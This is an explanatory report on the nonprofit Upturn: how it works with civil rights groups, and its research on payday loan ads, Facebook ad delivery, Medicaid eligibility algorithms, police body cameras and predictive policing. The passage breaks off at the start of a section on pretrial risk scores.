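# Upturn's theory of change: technologists working for civil rights advocates

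## What is Upturn, and how does it expect technical work to produce change?

Upturn is a small nonprofit in Washington, D.C., that studies how software and data affect people's access to housing, jobs, credit and public benefits, and how police and courts treat them. Its staff investigate particular systems, such as the services landlords use to screen prospective tenants, and work on the results with civil rights groups, lawyers, organizers, academics and officials. Upturn says its method is to "drive policy changes by combining rigorous research with deliberate advocacy."

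David Robinson and Harlan Yu founded Upturn in 2011 as a consulting firm called Robinson + Yu. Yu holds a doctorate in computer science from Princeton and, according to a profile by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, had worked at Google, the US Department of Labor and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The firm advised nonprofits and foundations on civil rights, surveillance, censorship, consumer privacy, voting and government transparency. It took the name Upturn in 2015, according to *Upturn inc*, a profile on the conservative-run site InfluenceWatch. In 2017 it became a 501(c)(3), a US charity that can receive tax-deductible donations. Robinson was a managing director until August 2018 and later worked at OpenAI.

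Since the change of legal form, almost all of Upturn's revenue has come from gifts and grants. In the tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Upturn Inc*, contributions make up at least 93 percent of revenue in every year from 2017 to 2023. Spending rose from $1.05 million in 2018 to $1.99 million in 2023. Revenue varies much more ($3.8 million in 2022, $0.8 million in 2023), probably because a multi-year grant counts as revenue in the year the funder commits it. When Upturn advertised for a new executive director in autumn 2025, it had 12 full-time staff and an annual budget of about $2 million.

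### The civil rights principles of 2014

Upturn's civil rights work developed around a forum that the Ford Foundation created for other reasons. In the early 2000s, long-established civil rights organizations and technology policy groups had fought each other over net neutrality, the principle that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. The foundation's *Lessons from Ford’s efforts to strengthen collaboration in civil rights* recounts that Ford, which was funding both sides, responded in 2011 by starting a roundtable, later known as the Table, to find common ground. Four civil rights organizations and six media justice or technology groups joined at the start. The education arm of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a national coalition of civil rights groups, hosted monthly meetings in Washington.

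In July 2013 Ford gave the firm $338,000 for one year. The grant record, Ford Foundation's *To help the Civil Rights Roundtable engage on issues of privacy*, lists three purposes: helping the roundtable with privacy and data issues, researching big data and access to finance, and identifying technical priorities for online voter registration. Eight months into the grant, on February 27, 2014, a coalition of 14 organizations released the *Civil Rights Principles for the Era of Big Data*. The signatories wanted their communities heard in the 90-day review of big data that the White House was then conducting. The Leadership Conference's *Civil and Human Rights Orgs Speak Out for the First Time* (2014) described the principles as the first public statement by national civil rights organizations on privacy and big data.

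The principles fill about a page, and each one asks something of companies, governments or both:

- An end to "high-tech profiling," with clear limits on new surveillance tools and strong audit mechanisms wherever anyone uses them.
- Fairness in automated decisions about jobs, health, education and lending. The test is a system's effect on real people, since a system blind to existing disparities can easily reinforce them.
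- Preservation of constitutional principles, including search warrants and independent oversight of law enforcement.
- Meaningful individual control over the personal information that corporations gather, and no disclosure of non-public information to the government without judicial process.
- Protection from inaccurate data, which requires showing people the data behind important decisions and letting them correct it.

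The signatories included the NAACP, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the National Urban League, the National Council of La Raza, Asian Americans Advancing Justice, the NOW Foundation and the Leadership Conference itself. Media and technology groups such as Free Press, the Center for Media Justice and Public Knowledge also signed. Robinson + Yu did not. Seven months later the firm described its role as "technical advisors" to the coalition. By 2018 Upturn claimed a larger role, listing "developing" the principles among its most notable work.

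The Ford grant probably paid for some of the advice behind the principles. The dates fit, the grant's first purpose was to help this roundtable with this subject, and Ford Foundation's *Lessons from the Table* credits consultants with helping members draft "position statements on civil rights principles." But Ford does not name the firm in that passage, it used several consultants, and its grant record does not mention the principles. The White House review that prompted the statement also began after Ford had approved the money. So the grant looks like general support for technical help, which the coalition had available when the review began. The evidence does not establish that the grant produced the principles or that Upturn wrote them.

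Advocacy groups were still using the one-page statement in 2019, when more than 40 organizations told Congress that any privacy law must be consistent with it, according to EPIC's *Over 40 Civil Rights, Civil Liberties, and Consumer Groups Call on Congress* (2019).

It immediately led policymakers and advocates to ask for concrete examples of where data became a civil rights problem. The firm responded in September 2014 with Robinson + Yu's *Civil Rights, Big Data, and Our Algorithmic Future* (2014), again with funding from Ford. Its four chapters cover finance, jobs, criminal justice and government data. Staff at several of the signatory groups commented on drafts, and Wade Henderson, the president of the Leadership Conference, wrote the foreword. The firm was due to present the findings at a Federal Trade Commission workshop three days after publication.

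One example of this work is the pages on E-Verify, the federal system employers use to check whether a new hire may legally work in the United States. The system compares the worker's details with several government databases, and small technical matters decide whether they match. Databases cut off long names at different points, a newly married worker's record may still hold the old name, and the government does not disclose how strict the matching algorithm is. When the match fails, the employer receives a notice that the worker may be ineligible, and the worker must contest it in a process that can take weeks. The system wrongly issued such notices for 0.2 percent of citizens, 0.9 percent of lawful permanent residents and 5.4 percent of other noncitizens who were entitled to work. Robinson + Yu drew all of this from existing work, and the error rates came from a study funded by the Department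 of Homeland Security. The firm selected the facts, explained them plainly, and set the error rates beside the National Immigration Law Center's legal argument that the notices encourage employers to hire only citizens, which usually violates antidiscrimination law.

### The reasoning in four premises

Nonprofits use the term "theory of change" for an account of how their activities are supposed to lead to the results they want. Upturn does not appear to have published one under that name. Its reports, job postings and announcements do imply an argument, which one can reconstruct as four premises:

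1. Automated systems shape people's opportunities, largely out of their sight.
2. The groups that defend those people lack the technical knowledge to contest the systems.
3. With that knowledge, the groups can make demands they could not make before.
4. Organized demands, backed by facts, change public rules and company practice.

Upturn's own writing supports the claim about automated systems most fully. The 2014 report opens with the claim that computers were increasingly making the key decisions about jobs, housing, healthcare and criminal justice. Most of its examples involve something the affected person cannot see. Data brokers sold marketing lists with titles like "Rural and Barely Making It," and people who had a legal right to correct their credit histories had no similar right over these profiles. Upturn also gave a legal reason for worry when it introduced its newsletter, Equal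 Future, in Freedom to Tinker's *Just launched — Equal Future*. It argued that civil rights protections "were designed against a factual background different from the one we face today." If that is right, a law can remain in force but protect people less, because no one has worked out how it applies to a matching algorithm or a hiring score.

Funders say directly that advocates lack technical knowledge, while Upturn mostly implies it. According to Ford's history of the Table, when automated decisions began to hurt vulnerable people, "few civil society organizations had expertise or resources to respond." Salmana Ahmed of the philanthropic organization Luminate makes the same case for funding Upturn in *Promoting equity and justice in digital technology*, writing that the public sector and civil society "often lack the tools and knowledge" to help shape such decisions, and that Upturn works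 to bridge the gap. The closest Upturn text is the newsletter's launch note, which mentions a shortage of time and attention, not technical knowledge.

This premise is also more dated than the others. For *Beyond Big Tech*, Chambers (2025) interviewed 23 technologists who work inside advocacy and other civil society organizations, and describes a shift over two decades from using outside experts to having technical staff of their own. One of the cases is the ACLU of Massachusetts, which started a data project in 2015. In 2020 a court ordered sheriffs and the state prison agency to report Covid data daily, and the data arrived as more than a dozen unwieldy spreadsheets. The ACLU's own staff turned them into a public dashboard that journalists, public defenders and prisoners' families used. An organization like that has much less need of a group like Upturn for routine analysis. But everyone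 in the study already held such a job, so it cannot show how many groups have no technologist, and Chambers deliberately left out informal and grassroots groups. The gap has most likely narrowed at large national organizations, but the study does not establish whether it has narrowed for a legal aid office or a tenants' union.

Steven Renderos, an Upturn board member who also runs the advocacy group MediaJustice, gave the clearest statement of how knowledge leads to new demands when Upturn (2025) announced its search for a director: "Communities need technologists who can translate how these systems work into action." Ford describes the work more practically, saying that consultants "do things that Table members don't have the time or skills to do." Upturn's own texts don't go quite as far. In the program description reproduced in Cause IQ's *Program areas at Upturn*, Upturn says it brings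 computer science, quantitative and legal expertise "to bear on the most pressing civil rights challenges," but it doesn't claim that partners then ask for different things.

A small piece of evidence from 2014 suggests that they do. The principles released that February asked in general terms for accurate data. By September, in The Leadership Conference's *New Report Highlights Where Big Data and Civil Rights Intersect*, Henderson, the head of the coalition, led with a specific system, E-Verify, and a number showing its higher error rate for foreign-born workers.

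Upturn does state the last premise, that facts plus organized pressure change rules and company practice, but it presents this as a record of success. In the 2025 announcement, it claims that its work with partners has shaped "national and local policy fights, litigation outcomes, corporate practices" and the agendas of other researchers and advocates. The 2014 report contains a better reason to think companies can change their practices. One hiring-software firm, Kenexa, gave applicants lower scores for long commutes because people who live nearby tend to stay in a job longer. Its competitor Evolv left distance out of the score because neighborhoods differ in racial makeup and using it could break employment law. The two companies made opposite choices about the same statistical pattern, so the practice was open to argument.

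It is much harder to say how much of any given change Upturn caused. The standard example is Google's ban on advertisements for payday loans. Upturn claims to have persuaded Google "together with financial justice advocates," Ford credits the Table, and Ahmed credits Upturn with having "led" online platforms to act. These accounts are compatible, but all of them come from parties with a stake in the success, and none explains why Google decided as it did. Ford also reports that the Table took part in the campaign that led the Federal Communications Commission in 2015 to cap the price of phone calls from prison, but the phone companies sued, and a federal appeals court struck down the rule in June 2017.

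### How Upturn's account of itself has changed

The four premises best fit Upturn as it was from 2014 to 2018. Upturn has since changed how it describes itself, and its most recent description presents the problem quite differently. *2016 Technology Policy Fellow* (2015) and *Policy Analyst* (2018) are Upturn job postings. The mission text was on Upturn's website in November 2025, and the purpose text had replaced it by July 2026.

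| Text | Problem | Partners | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upturn, 2015 posting | "Big data" systems increasingly make key decisions about people; also internet censorship abroad and online payday lending | "Clients we believe in"; leading civil rights organizations | Help clients shape public policy; ensure that automated systems "advance social justice" |
| Upturn, 2018 posting | "Patterns of inequity, especially those rooted in race and poverty" | Many of the nation's leading civil rights and public interest organizations | "Equity and justice in the design, governance, and use of digital technology" |
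| Upturn, mission text | Technology can reinforce "systemic injustices found everywhere in our society" | Local and national advocates, litigators, organizers, academics, policymakers | Equity and justice in technology, and "transformative social change" |
| Upturn, purpose text | Corporations use AI to exploit working people and concentrate wealth; governments use it to enforce austerity and violate rights | The same kinds of partners, plus "movements" | Challenge "material harms"; support movements for "a just economic system that meets people's needs" |

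In 2015, civil rights was one of several projects Upturn listed. A companion posting, Upturn's *Associate* (2015), offered recruits the chance to "build better software tools for Congress" and to help policy leaders "unlock the Internet's potential while managing its risks." Three years later, Upturn no longer had clients and focused entirely on inequity. Its partners were still mainly national organizations. By the time of its mission text, they also included local advocates, organizers and litigators. Upturn still says there that technology "should advance justice" and goes wrong "without focused attention."

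The purpose text drops that hope of steering. It now describes corporations and governments as the agents of the harm and technology as their instrument. This somewhat weakens the older reasoning. If E-Verify rejects eligible workers because of badly matched names, explaining the error gives its operators a reason to fix it. But if a state adopts software in order to cut benefits, it learns nothing new from proof that the software cuts benefits. The facts are then useful mainly to people who can force a change by suing, organizing or voting, so supporting movements makes more sense than advising policymakers. Still, Upturn's work seems to have changed less than its language. Several recent projects listed under the new text still depend on persuading a regulator or a court: regulatory proposals on workplace technology, a push for action by the Biden administration, and an argument that civil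 rights law should require companies to search for less discriminatory algorithms.

Upturn adopted the sharper language while Yu was still director, before it chose his successor. Yu announced in October 2025 that he would step down the following June, after nearly 15 years in charge. The posting for his successor, with applications due on November 24, already contains the passage on material harms, corporate power and movements. Upturn then looked for a leader with "a long-term political vision." Upturn (2026) announced the choice of Tina M. Park on April 17, and she took over on May 11. Park is a sociologist who previously led inclusive research and design at the Partnership on AI and contributed to the Luddite Lab Resource Hub at the Distributed AI Research Institute. When she was appointed, she promised research and advocacy to see that "powerful interests are held accountable" for the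 harm that digital technologies do.

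## How does Upturn choose issues and put research to use with its partners?

Upturn sorts its work into six issue areas: criminal courts, credit and finance, housing, labor and employment, policing, and public benefits. A seventh heading, "Across the Field," covers research and legal work that bears on several areas, including audits, in which researchers give an automated system controlled inputs and measure the outputs. Some of the areas are narrower than they sound. According to Upturn's *About*, the housing work is mostly about digital records and the screening services that landlords use, and the public benefits work is mostly about who qualifies for programs like Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes.

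Upturn does not appear to have published a procedure for choosing projects within these areas. When it advertised for a research associate to start in 2025, it mentioned "priority issues" and said it tries to include the whole staff in strategic decisions, but it did not say who sets the priorities or what would lead it to drop one.

Upturn's projects suggest three criteria for choosing issues, though Upturn may not think about its choices this way. Usually, a technology helps decide whether people get something basic, like an apartment, a job or medical care, another group is already campaigning on the issue, and pressure could plausibly change a law, an official's position or a company policy. Eviction records meet all three criteria. According to Upturn's *Our Work*, a catalogue of its projects, screening companies repackage court records into reports for landlords, who regularly reject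 anyone with an eviction history, whatever the outcome of the case. When Upturn testified on the subject to the Council of the District of Columbia in October 2020, local housing advocates had been working on renter protections for years, and the Council was considering bills.

Upturn has also dismissed some well-publicized issues. Aaron Rieke, a co-author of the 2014 report on big data, argued in 2016 that much of the alarm about "social media scores" had become unrealistic. In 2022 the policy analyst Emma Weil co-wrote an article explaining that period-tracking apps were not the main form of digital evidence likely to appear in abortion prosecutions. Upturn seems to care more about whether a technology is actually used in harmful ways than about how frightening it sounds.

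The criteria don't fit every project. A 2016 report on what internet providers can see of their customers' traffic had an obvious official audience, since the Federal Communications Commission was writing privacy rules, but nobody's access to housing or work depended on it. The bigger problem with the inference is that it relies only on the projects Upturn took on. A list of the ideas it turned down would be much better evidence.

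### Payday loan ads

Payday loans are small, short-term loans at very high interest. By 2015 about half the states restricted them to some degree, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, was considering a nationwide rule. Upturn's *Led Astray* (2015), by Rieke and Logan Koepke, looked at how online lenders found customers anyway. The answer was largely "lead generators," companies that collect the details of people who want a loan and sell them. Upturn explained the trade with an invented borrower, Becky of Philadelphia, who searches for "need money to pay bills":

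1. Becky clicks on an ad for SpeedyLoans, which owes the search engine $10 for the click.
2. SpeedyLoans is a one-person marketing business and lends nothing. It collects her application, bank account numbers included, and sells it for $75 to a larger lead generator that she never hears of.
3. The larger company auctions her application to lenders within moments. The winner pays $150 to have her redirected to its website.
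4. The lender deposits $500 in her account. Three months later, after repeatedly paying fees to postpone the due date, she has repaid $1,200.
5. Both middlemen keep selling her data at lower prices, and she starts getting calls about new loans and debt relief.

A click on an ad for the search term "payday loans" could cost more than $10, and a lead could sell for as much as $200. The search engine therefore earned money from ads that often led to loans the borrower's state did not allow.

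To check this, the researchers searched Google and Bing between July and October 2015 from internet addresses in Pennsylvania, New York and Vermont, which all have strong payday lending laws. They saw many payday ads in each state, nearly all from lead generators. They clicked through and filled in the forms with test data, including a local address. The sites almost always accepted the data, and some reported that they had found a matching lender. One wrongly stated that Pennsylvania let payday lenders charge any rate the borrower agreed to. The researchers never completed a loan because they gave no valid bank details. The tests show that such ads ran but don't measure how common they were.

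The findings were especially awkward for Google because it already had rules for payday ads. Advertisers had to obey state law, and their ads were supposed to appear only on searches containing "payday loan" or a similar term. Upturn found ads that broke the first rule, and it also got payday ads when it searched for "i need money to pay my rent." Advocates could now argue that Google was failing to enforce its own rules, which is an easier argument to win than one about whether payday lending should exist.

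Upturn said ad platforms could leave things as they were, pay for more human review, or adopt a rule simple enough for software to enforce. That rule might be a complete ban on payday loan ads, which Facebook had adopted that August, or a block on the ads in states that restricted those loans. Upturn leaned toward a simple rule but didn't insist on a complete ban, and it urged the platforms to consult civil rights and financial advocates.

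On May 11, 2016, Google announced that it would ban ads for any loan due within 60 days and, in the United States, any loan with an annual rate of 36 percent or more (Graff, *An update to our AdWords policy on lending products*, 2016). The rate limit extended the ban beyond payday loans to high-cost installment loans. Americans for Financial Reform's *Google's Payday Lending Announcement* (2016) lists 11 organizations that Google consulted, including the NAACP, the Leadership Conference and Upturn. The list also includes four of the five organizations that Upturn had thanked by name for their help with *Led Astray*, so the report had probably circulated among the people Google later consulted.

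Upturn makes a fairly modest claim about its part in Google's ban on payday loan ads. In *Google was right to get tough on payday loan ads*, Rieke wrote that Upturn belonged to a coalition that worked with Google on the policy, and that Upturn's report "helped spark the conversation" behind it. Common Sense Media, another participant, gives this some support. Its *Kids Action Applauds Google for Banning Payday Lending Ads* credits talks between Google and the coalition, and cites Upturn's report on how the ads work.

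Google's ban stayed in force, but many payday loan ads got past it. Two months after it took effect, Search Engine Land's *Why are payday loan ads still showing on Google after the ban?* reported that payday ads still filled the available slots. Most came from lead generators whose pages advertised rates below 36 percent, with fine print saying that the actual lender might charge a different rate. A year after the ban began, American Banker's *Payday lenders are finding ways around Google's ad ban* reported that, according to a person who had kept notes of a conversation with Google officials, an advertiser could offer high-cost loans elsewhere on its website as long as neither the ad nor the first page mentioned them. The payday chain ACE Cash Express advertised with such a landing page. Other advertisers showed their high rates openly, including one lender whose landing page listed annual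 rates of 206 to 425 percent.

Google removed the ads that American Banker had found and told the publication that they broke the policy. It had also reported disabling more than five million payday ads in the first six months. That number shows real effort, but nobody can calculate a success rate without knowing how many ads got through. *Led Astray* had identified the weak point, which is that payday advertisers had shown they would disregard platform policies. A simple rule lets software block ads that openly state a forbidden rate, but it is much less effective against a middleman who states an allowed one.

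The coalition considered the ban insufficient. In Americans for Financial Reform's *Google Takes Down Over Five Million Payday Loan Ads* (2017), Upturn and seven other groups praised the company but said an internet company "cannot be the main barrier" to abusive lending, and called for CFPB rules. Google's *High APR Personal Loans (US specific)* policy still bars US ads for personal loans with an APR of 36 percent or more, and explicitly applies the limit to lead generators.

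### Facebook's ad delivery

Upturn's work on Facebook concerns people who never see an ad, whereas the harm from payday loan ads came from people seeing them. In 2016, public criticism focused on Facebook's advertisers, who could choose or exclude users by "ethnic affinity," the company's guess at their racial and cultural interests. Rieke wrote then that Facebook should do more to prevent discrimination in housing, credit and employment ads. Later research shifted attention to ad delivery, the step in which Facebook itself decides which of the people an advertiser has targeted will see the ad.

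Suppose an employer aims a job ad at every adult in a state and pays for 10,000 views. Millions of people qualify, so Facebook's software has to choose who sees it. If 8,000 of the views go to men, the employer has not excluded women and may not know about the imbalance. Facebook made the decision to show the ad to more men, though the ad's wording or picture, which the employer chose, could be part of the cause.

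*Discrimination Through Optimization*, which Rieke, his Upturn colleague Miranda Bogen and four other researchers released in April 2019, found skews of this kind in real ad delivery. According to Upturn's summary, Facebook can skew the delivery of job and housing ads by race and gender "even when advertisers target broad audiences." The finding is important because a broad audience rules out the usual explanation, that a biased advertiser asked for a biased audience.

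Two more studies by overlapping teams followed in December 2019. One found that Facebook in effect charged political campaigns more to reach users whose inferred politics did not match the ad. The other examined "Special Audiences," a Facebook ad-targeting tool, and showed that removing demographic features from a system's inputs can fail to remove bias from its results. This matters because the most obvious remedy is to stop the software from using gender or race.

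In November 2018, five months before the study was published, Upturn filed an amicus brief (a written argument from someone who is not a party to the case) in *Onuoha v. Facebook*, a housing discrimination suit. Facebook's possible defense was Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. Upturn argued that the law should not fully protect Facebook's ad platform, because Facebook took part in targeting and delivering ads independently of its advertisers. It made similar arguments about financial services ads in *Opiotennione v. Facebook* in 2020 and insurance ads in *Liapes v. Facebook* in 2021. The study gave these later briefs measurements to cite. To protect this kind of research, Upturn also joined the ACLU and others in arguing in *Van Buren v. United States*, a 2020 Supreme Court case, that breaking a website's terms of service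 should not be a federal computer crime, because treating it as one would discourage people from testing websites for discrimination.

In December 2022 Upturn moved from advising courts to representing a client. With the law firm Gupta Wessler, it filed a charge at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, on behalf of Real Women in Trucking, a group for women truck drivers. They asked the agency to investigate Meta, Facebook's parent company, for steering job ads away from users because of their gender and age. The evidence came from ads that employers had published on Facebook, so the pattern is hard to dismiss as a quirk of an academic test. Upturn's catalogue lists the filing but no ruling.

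Meta has since tried to reduce discrimination in how it delivers certain ads for economic opportunities, though Upturn does not claim that its research or the charge caused Meta to act. Researchers at Princeton and the University of Southern California analyzed Meta's effort in a 2025 conference paper. In June 2025, Mitra Ebadolahi, who had worked on the charge, turned their analysis into a shorter explainer, with feedback from Aleksandra Korolova, a co-author of the 2019 study. Upturn wrote the explainer to show lawyers and enforcement agencies the main choices involved in such a fix, which can determine how much it achieves. For example, a company has to choose which ads to cover, and the fix won't change the others.

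### Medicaid home care

Upturn's benefits work began with helping lawyers who already had a case. In 2020 it helped the New York Legal Assistance Group settle a lawsuit over Supplemental Security Income, a federal program for poor people who are elderly or disabled. The program sets a low limit on the assets recipients may own. When the first of the month fell on a weekend or holiday, the Social Security Administration paid recipients early, and its system counted the early payment as an asset. That pushed some people over the limit, and the agency cut off their benefits or took money back. Upturn reports that this happened to thousands of people.

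In September 2022 Upturn, Legal Aid of Arkansas and the National Health Law Program launched the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, a website and network meant to make that kind of help less dependent on a single lawsuit. Its case studies describe how a system cut people's benefits, what strategy advocates used and how the dispute ended, and they give the advocates' contact details. A guide from November 2025 matches problems a lawyer might see in benefits agencies' automated letters to their likely causes in the computer system, and suggests where to demand a fix.

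*Calculated Need*, an October 2025 report by Osman, Paul and Weil, examines a system whose problems come more from its design than from bugs. The report covers Home and Community-Based Services, the Medicaid programs that pay for care at home for elderly and disabled people, including help with bathing, dressing and meals. Federal policy ties these services to an "institutional level of care," meaning roughly that a person would otherwise be in an institution such as a nursing home. Each state decides how to measure that. The report compares the algorithms of Mississippi, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey and Washington, DC, and traces how three of the five developed theirs with vendors.

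In Missouri, an assessor meets the applicant and works through a standardized questionnaire, the interRAI Home Care assessment. An algorithm simple enough to follow by hand then converts the answers to some of the questions into points. An applicant needs at least 18 points to qualify for home care. Even a serious difficulty adds nothing to the score if it comes up only in the unused questions. If the state raised the threshold to 19, fewer people would qualify even though nobody's health had changed. Upturn notes that states make different choices to control the size and makeup of the eligible group, so someone who gets home care in one state might not get it in many others.

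The researchers conclude from this that the algorithms are political and budgetary tools. Emily Paul, one of the researchers, told STAT (2025) that people discuss the tools as if they measured need, when "they're actually attempting to limit how many people are eligible." A state official could reply that a limited budget requires some cutoff, and that a fixed score treats applicants more evenly than a caseworker's judgment. The differences between states show that the cutoffs are choices, but they are weaker evidence about motive. The report's historical research and vendor case studies matter more on that question. Upturn makes a further objection in Tech Policy Press' *Automation and the Fight for Care*, which holds even if the officials mean well. It argues that once an algorithm is in place, people argue about how it scores them and no longer about why care should depend on a score at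 all.

This leads Upturn to an unusual position for a group of technologists, that no algorithm of this kind can be fair and some only do less harm than others. AUCD's *State's use of automated eligibility determinations for Medicaid HCBS* (2026), which announced Upturn's March 2026 presentation of the report to disability advocates, said the presentation would discuss the reasons for this position.

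The Hub's next guide, from January 2026, nonetheless gives technical advice to the states. A 2025 federal law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, requires some people on Medicaid to report that they work. The Hub warns that millions could lose coverage, although the vast majority either work or are exempt, through what it calls procedural termination, where an eligible person loses coverage because the reporting process fails. The guide recommends simpler rules and software, designs that suit their users, and ways to hold vendors accountable. This advice is compatible with the Hub's other publication. Calling the home care cutoff an error misses the point if the cutoff is meant to hold down spending, but many states presumably don't want to drop eligible workers over a failed form, and those states can use the advice.

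### Who sets the agenda

The national groups in the payday campaign had picked the issue before Upturn arrived, and they brought political influence that a small research organization lacks. Google's announcement quotes Wade Henderson of the Leadership Conference and nobody from Upturn. Upturn chose to target search ads, where one company could change the rules nationwide without waiting for Congress.

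In their work on Facebook, Upturn and its academic co-authors seem to have set most of the agenda themselves. They used other people's lawsuits to make an argument they were already developing. Real Women in Trucking played a larger role, because its charge put a group of workers with jobs at stake behind what had been mainly a research finding. Upturn does not explain whether the truckers' group approached it with a complaint or Upturn sought out a client.

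Legal aid lawyers and organizers have had more say in the benefits work. The New York lawyers needed help with the system behind their lawsuit. More recently, Caring Majority Rising, an advocacy group, surveyed people affected when New York handed a home care program to a single company, and Upturn analyzed the responses. *Calculated Need* is more clearly Upturn's own project. It argues against scoring people at all, which is more than a lawyer needs to argue to get one client's care restored.

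The difference probably depends on whether people can tell that something has happened to them. Someone who loses home care gets a letter and can take it to a legal aid office, so the lawyers hear about the problem first. A woman who never sees an ad for a trucking job gets no such notice, so researchers have to measure who gets the ads before any partner has a case to bring.

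## How did Upturn come to work on policing and the criminal courts, and does it still?

The civil rights principles of 2014 included a call for limits on police surveillance, and Upturn's report that September had a chapter on criminal justice. Policing became Upturn's main subject soon afterwards. After a police officer killed Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, that August, departments across the country began buying body cameras, and Upturn's civil rights partners needed a position on them. Upturn at first asked police to follow better rules, but by 2020 it wanted them to have less money and fewer tools. Since early 2023 it has published almost nothing on the subject.

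### Body cameras

In May 2015 Upturn coordinated a joint statement, *Civil Rights Principles on Body Worn Cameras*, that by Upturn's count 34 organizations endorsed. The signatories wrote that police cameras "may play a valuable role in the present and future of policing," but only with safeguards. They wanted departments to write their policies in public, record every use of force, carefully limit face recognition, and give footage to criminal defendants and people filing complaints. They also wanted officers to write their reports before watching the footage, because an officer who has seen the video may describe what it appears to show instead of what he saw.

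Some of Upturn's partners were less hopeful about body cameras. Malkia Cyril, who ran the Center for Media Justice, said in Free Press's *Officers Wearing Body Cameras Must Protect Civil Rights* that cameras "are not the answer" and might increase racial profiling.

Upturn and the Leadership Conference then used the principles to grade departments' written policies. The first edition, *Police Body Worn Cameras* (2015), covered 25 departments, the 2016 edition covered 51, and the 2017 edition covered 75. The eight criteria were whether a department published its policy, limited officers' discretion over when to record, protected the privacy of people on film, kept officers from watching footage before writing reports, limited how long it kept footage, guarded against tampering and misuse, let people who filed complaints see the footage, and limited face recognition.

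The 2017 results were poor. According to The Leadership Conference's *Updated Scorecard and New Report Examine Local Police Body Camera Programs*, only 4 of the 75 departments expressly let people filing misconduct complaints see all the relevant footage. Seven placed any limit on face recognition, and 11 deleted unneeded footage within six months. None always made officers write their reports before watching the footage, although 13 restricted viewing in some cases, mostly after serious uses of force. Of the 51 departments in the previous edition, 26 had the same scores, 18 improved slightly and seven got worse.

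Upturn also pressed individual cities. In March 2017 Yu told the Philadelphia City Council that its police department's camera policy fell short of national best practice. The next month, Upturn and its partners asked the court in *Floyd v. City of New York* to make the New York Police Department (NYPD) strengthen its draft rules.

In the autumn of 2017, the police department in Washington, D.C., released a study of its body cameras. The researchers found no statistically significant effect on how often officers used force or how many complaints the city received. Yu took this as a reason to doubt the cameras' other promised benefits too. That December, Yu and Cyril (2017) argued in *The Benefits of Police Body Cams are a Myth* that the cameras "mirror the power and the interests of the police," and that without deeper reforms nobody should expect them to bring meaningful transparency or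 accountability.

The study supports only part of that argument. As the ACLU noted, it tested whether cameras deter misconduct, and footage might still help settle what happened in a disputed case. The scorecards are better evidence here, since footage does little for accountability if hardly any department guarantees complainants access to it. But that is a reason to change the policies, as Upturn had been trying to do since 2015. Yu had probably lost confidence that departments would agree to change them.

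Upturn also lobbied the companies that supply the police, whose decisions could reach much further than a single department's, as with Google's decision on payday loan ads. When the camera maker Axon offered free body cameras to every American police officer in April 2017, Yu warned that departments would rush to accept them before settling the difficult policy questions. A year later Upturn, the Leadership Conference, Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy & Technology and 41 other organizations wrote to Axon's AI ethics board. According to Upturn, they raised serious concerns about the direction of Axon's products, including the possible addition of real-time face recognition to body cameras.

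### Predictive policing

Predictive policing software uses past police data to forecast where crime will occur or who will be involved. David Robinson and Logan Koepke surveyed the country's 50 largest police forces for Upturn's *Stuck in a Pattern*, published in August 2016. At least 20 had used such a system, and at least 11 more were exploring one. On the day of publication, 17 organizations released a critical statement that Upturn had helped draft.

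The main problem is that police records show only the crime that police see or hear about, which depends partly on where they patrol. Suppose two neighborhoods have the same amount of crime, but officers have spent more time in the first and recorded 60 offenses there, against 40 in the second. Software that learns from these records will forecast more crime in the first neighborhood, and police will send more patrols there. Those patrols will record more offenses, making the next forecast even more lopsided. StateScoop's *As 'predictive policing' data tools spread nationwide* quotes the researchers' warning of "a cycle of self-fulfilling prophecies."

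This feedback should be stronger for offenses that officers discover themselves, such as drug possession, than for those that victims report, such as burglary. Brian MacDonald, chief executive of PredPol, a prominent vendor, argued in reply to journalists in 2021 that the company's forecasts were unbiased because it used "crime data as reported to the police by the victims themselves." PredPol also left race out of its software and advised departments not to forecast drug crimes.

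The journalists had obtained 5.9 million PredPol forecasts for 38 police agencies. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) gives several reasons to doubt MacDonald's defense. Experts and police said the data included incidents reported by officers, and four agencies forecast drug crimes against the company's advice. Victims' reports are uneven too. According to federal figures, white victims of violent crime are less likely than Black or Latino victims to go to the police.

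The forecasts did fall more heavily on neighborhoods with more Black, Latino and poor residents. That doesn't prove they were wrong, since some of those neighborhoods may have had more crime. PredPol's founders had studied a version that spread the forecasts more evenly, and it matched later crime reports less well. MacDonald said such a change would reduce protection for the neighborhoods with the most victims. His objection is serious, but the founders' test can't settle the question because the later crime reports have the same gaps as the earlier ones.

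Upturn also questioned whether the software reduced crime. In Upturn's *Predictive Policing Is Happening Now*, Robinson reported that he knew of only two rigorous US studies by researchers with no stake in the method's success. Both came from the RAND Corporation, and neither found a safety benefit, though several studies by the tools' developers did. Two studies are limited evidence, especially since one evaluated an early version of Chicago's system and the other a tool that police in Shreveport, Louisiana, had built themselves.

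Chicago's system, the "heat list," scored people on how likely they were to shoot someone or be shot. It began in 2013 by flagging about 400 people. When Upturn analyzed newly released data in June 2017, the list had grown to almost 400,000 people, and about 290,000 of them had scores that police said would bring more scrutiny. Age was the most important factor in a person's score.

In 2016, Upturn was still open to police using the technology, but it wanted independent testing, data that reflected communities' priorities, and informed public approval before a department used a system. Robinson praised a project in Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina, that forecast which officers were likely to have a bad encounter with the public, so the department could offer them counseling. That December, in the Slate article *Predictive Policing Isn't About the Future*, Koepke still hoped vendors would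 find less biased data and build "more thoughtful feedback loops."

### Risk scores before trial

A pretrial risk assessment scores how likely an arrested person is to miss court or be rearrested if a judge releases them before trial. Many jurisdictions built bail reform around these tools, and there are good arguments for them. Under money bail, a poor person who poses little risk can stay in jail while a riskier person with money goes home. A score need not depend on wealth, and officials can compare its forecasts with what happened, which is much harder to do with a judge's hunch. If most defendants score low, judges also have a reason to release them.

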